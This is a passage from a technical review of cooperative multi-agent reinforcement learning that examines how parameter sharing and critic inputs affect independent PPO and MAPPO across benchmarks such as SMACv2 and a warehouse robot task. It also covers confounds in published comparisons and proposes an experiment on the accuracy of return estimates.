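The testing procedure may also have lowered independent PPO's results. During training, the robots drew their actions at random from the policy's probabilities, but in the test each took its most probable action. In four of the nine scenarios, robots trained with independent PPO delivered fewer products in the test than late in training. The drop could be due to the test problems being new. It could also be due to the lack of randomness, since all robots shared one policy and those in similar situations may have chosen the same action and blocked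 one another.

#### How well the critics predicted

Bahrpeyma and colleagues also recorded how well each critic predicted its targets. They used the explained variance,

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)},$$

where $G$ is the target and $V$ the prediction. It is 1 for a perfect critic and 0 for one that always predicts the mean. MAPPO's central critic reached high values in all nine scenarios, while the local critic of independent PPO stayed markedly lower.

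A simple model shows why sharing can't close this gap. Suppose the team return is the sum of $N$ robots' contributions, which are independent and have equal variance. If a critic's input reveals the contributions of one robot and its eight neighbours and nothing about the others, the critic can explain at most $9/N$ of the variance in the team return, or 45 per cent with 20 robots and 19 per cent with 48. More training data can bring a local critic closer to this limit but can't raise it. The limit is less severe in real factories, since a queue in one place often indicates a queue elsewhere.

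The recorded values don't isolate the effect of the critic's input. The two versions of PPO learned different policies, so their critics had different returns to predict. Each critic's targets also contain its own later predictions, so a critic can match its targets without predicting actual deliveries well.

#### SMACv2

SMACv2 is a newer version of the StarCraft benchmark that varies the units and starting positions from battle to battle. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) used SMACv2 to compare independent PPO and MAPPO with ICRL, a method that learns to reach goals. ICRL learned fastest. MAPPO ended with the best policy in teams of five, but ICRL won more often in teams of ten. The results for independent PPO are unclear because the paper describes its win rate both as effectively zero and as non-trivial.

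Independent PPO can do well on SMACv2 with enough data. *MARL-GPT* trained it on a billion observations to produce expert examples. In five-against-five battles, the trained agents won 87 per cent of the time with Protoss units, 91 per cent with Terran units and 72 per cent with Zerg units. When outnumbered by one, they won 48 to 61 per cent of battles. A very low score after shorter training therefore doesn't show that local inputs are too limited for the task.

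*Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its method, MACA, significantly outperformed every method it was compared with on SMACv2. MACA changes how the agents divide credit for a common reward, so this result is evidence about credit assignment, not about weight sharing.

#### Sharing switched off in newer tasks

In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO with and without parameter sharing. They used 18 tasks with five seeds each: six with robot hands, six with swarms of small drones, three with traffic lights and three with voltage control in power grids. They measured the team's return under normal conditions and under noise or attacks, and how well the team recovered after a disturbance.

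Overall, sharing often lowered all three measures. The reported test has 161 degrees of freedom, which implies 162 pairs of results and matches 18 tasks, three algorithms and three measures. But the three measures come from the same trained networks, so the pairs aren't independent and the result is less certain than the reported significance level ($p < 0.001$) suggests. A third of the results also come from HAPPO, which updates agents one after another, and sharing interferes with this process.

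In a further analysis, sharing helped homogeneous agents, and Li and colleagues recommend it only for them. Whether the agents in the traffic tasks count as homogeneous depends on the definition, because all the traffic lights have the same observation and action spaces, but Li and colleagues say that different junctions need different strategies. In additional tests on three older benchmarks, they found that sharing helped only in StarCraft. This fits with the large gains that Yu and colleagues measured there, but it also means that StarCraft is a poor guide to how much sharing helps elsewhere.

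*CocoRNA* (2026), in which several agents jointly design RNA sequences, found a smaller effect. Over six runs, agents that shared a policy did slightly worse than agents with separate policies. The agents work on different parts of the problem, and the study suggests that their data interfered with one another in the shared network.

### Confounds

Comparisons often use parameter sharing on both sides by default. PyMARL, a widely used code library for StarCraft experiments, was originally written for agents that all share their parameters, and Papoudakis and colleagues had to extend it to train separate networks. Yu and colleagues shared weights in every algorithm and in all but one task, where a speaker and a listener have different observations and actions. All three learners in AssemblyGrid also use a shared network to choose actions. In such comparisons, "independent" describes the critic's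 input or the learning rule, and the results don't show how agents with separate weights would perform.

Shared and separate networks may also differ in whether they receive agents' identities. In Papoudakis and colleagues' benchmark, networks receive an agent's identity when they share weights, so the comparison can't show the effect of sharing alone. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* adds identities to its shared network so that agents can take on different roles. Separating the effects of sharing and identities requires testing separate weights, shared weights, and shared weights with identities, as Fu and colleagues do in StarCraft.

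The rewards also limit what these comparisons can show about estimating the team return. Every task in Papoudakis and colleagues' benchmark gives all agents the same reward, and Yu and colleagues also use common rewards throughout. In the football scenarios, this reward is the sum of what the individual players would have earned. AssemblyGrid adds a small individual bonus for offering to join an operation, but nearly all the reward is common. An agent in these tests therefore always receives the signal it needs to estimate the team return. If parameter sharing improves the result, it does so by helping agents learn from this signal, not by replacing rewards they can't see.

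Training time and tuning can matter as much as the algorithm. Papoudakis and colleagues gave PPO, A2C and COMA ten times as many steps as the methods that reuse old experience, such as QMIX. They argue that this is fair because a fast simulator generates new experience quickly. But in the warehouse, where robots acting at random rarely deliver anything, the extra steps also gave these algorithms ten times as many chances to discover the reward. The researchers tuned each algorithm on one task per environment, with three seeds, and reused the settings for that environment's other tasks. Li and colleagues found that such settings affected the results more than the choice of algorithm in nine of their 18 tasks.

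Most ablations also vary policy sharing and critic sharing together. Papoudakis et al. and Yu et al. share both the policy and the critic, or neither, so their results can't show whether the team benefits from better return estimates or from a policy that learns from more experience. Chu and Ye's walking robots did well when they shared only the policy but badly when they also shared the critic, so the two kinds of sharing can have opposite effects.

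### An experiment on the accuracy of return estimates

To isolate the effect of sharing on return estimates, one could freeze the agents' policy and train only critics. If the policy kept learning, sharing would change the agents' behaviour and therefore the returns that the critics have to predict. The experiment would record many episodes under the frozen policy and use them to train four kinds of critic:

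- a separate local critic for each agent, trained only on that agent's observations;
- one local critic for all agents;
- the same shared critic with the agents' identities added;
- a central critic.

Critics with shared parameters, independent critics and centrally trained critics would all learn to predict the recorded team return, and the test would compare their predictions with the returns in new episodes. Repeating this with 10, 100 and 1,000 training episodes would show whether parameter sharing raises the accuracy a critic can ultimately reach or only helps it reach the same accuracy with fewer episodes.

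The expected squared error of a critic with input $x$ has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V(x) - G)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(G \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(V(x) - \mathbb{E}[G \mid x])^2\big].$$

Error in a local critic's estimate of the team's return comes partly from information missing from its input and partly from imperfect learning. Sharing the critic among agents can reduce only the error from imperfect learning, whereas a central critic can also reduce the error from missing information.

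In the example where robot A can't see whether robot B is two or ten steps from its delivery, the team return is 1.62 or 1.16. Its variance, about 0.053, is the first part of a local critic's error. The second part, the learning error, adds about 0.005 if A estimates the mean from ten independent visits to this situation, and about 0.001 if it uses 40 independent visits pooled from four robots. Sharing therefore removes three quarters of the learning error but only about 7 per cent of the total error, while a well-trained central critic could remove nearly all of the total. Sharing would help much more in situations that a robot has rarely or never visited itself.

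A second version of the experiment would train each agent on only its individual reward but still test the critics against the team return. A shared local critic would probably predict the agent's own return well and the team's return badly. Multiplying its prediction by the number of agents and comparing the result with the actual team return would show how much they differ in practice.

None of the large comparisons separately measures the effect of parameter sharing on the accuracy of return estimates. Papoudakis and colleagues compare agents with and without sharing but measure only how well they perform. Yu and colleagues compare the prediction errors of different critics, but they use this to decide how a critic should represent units that have died in battle. Bahrpeyma and colleagues come closest, since they track how well local and central critics predict their targets, but their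 agents share weights throughout. It is unclear whether anyone else has measured this effect.
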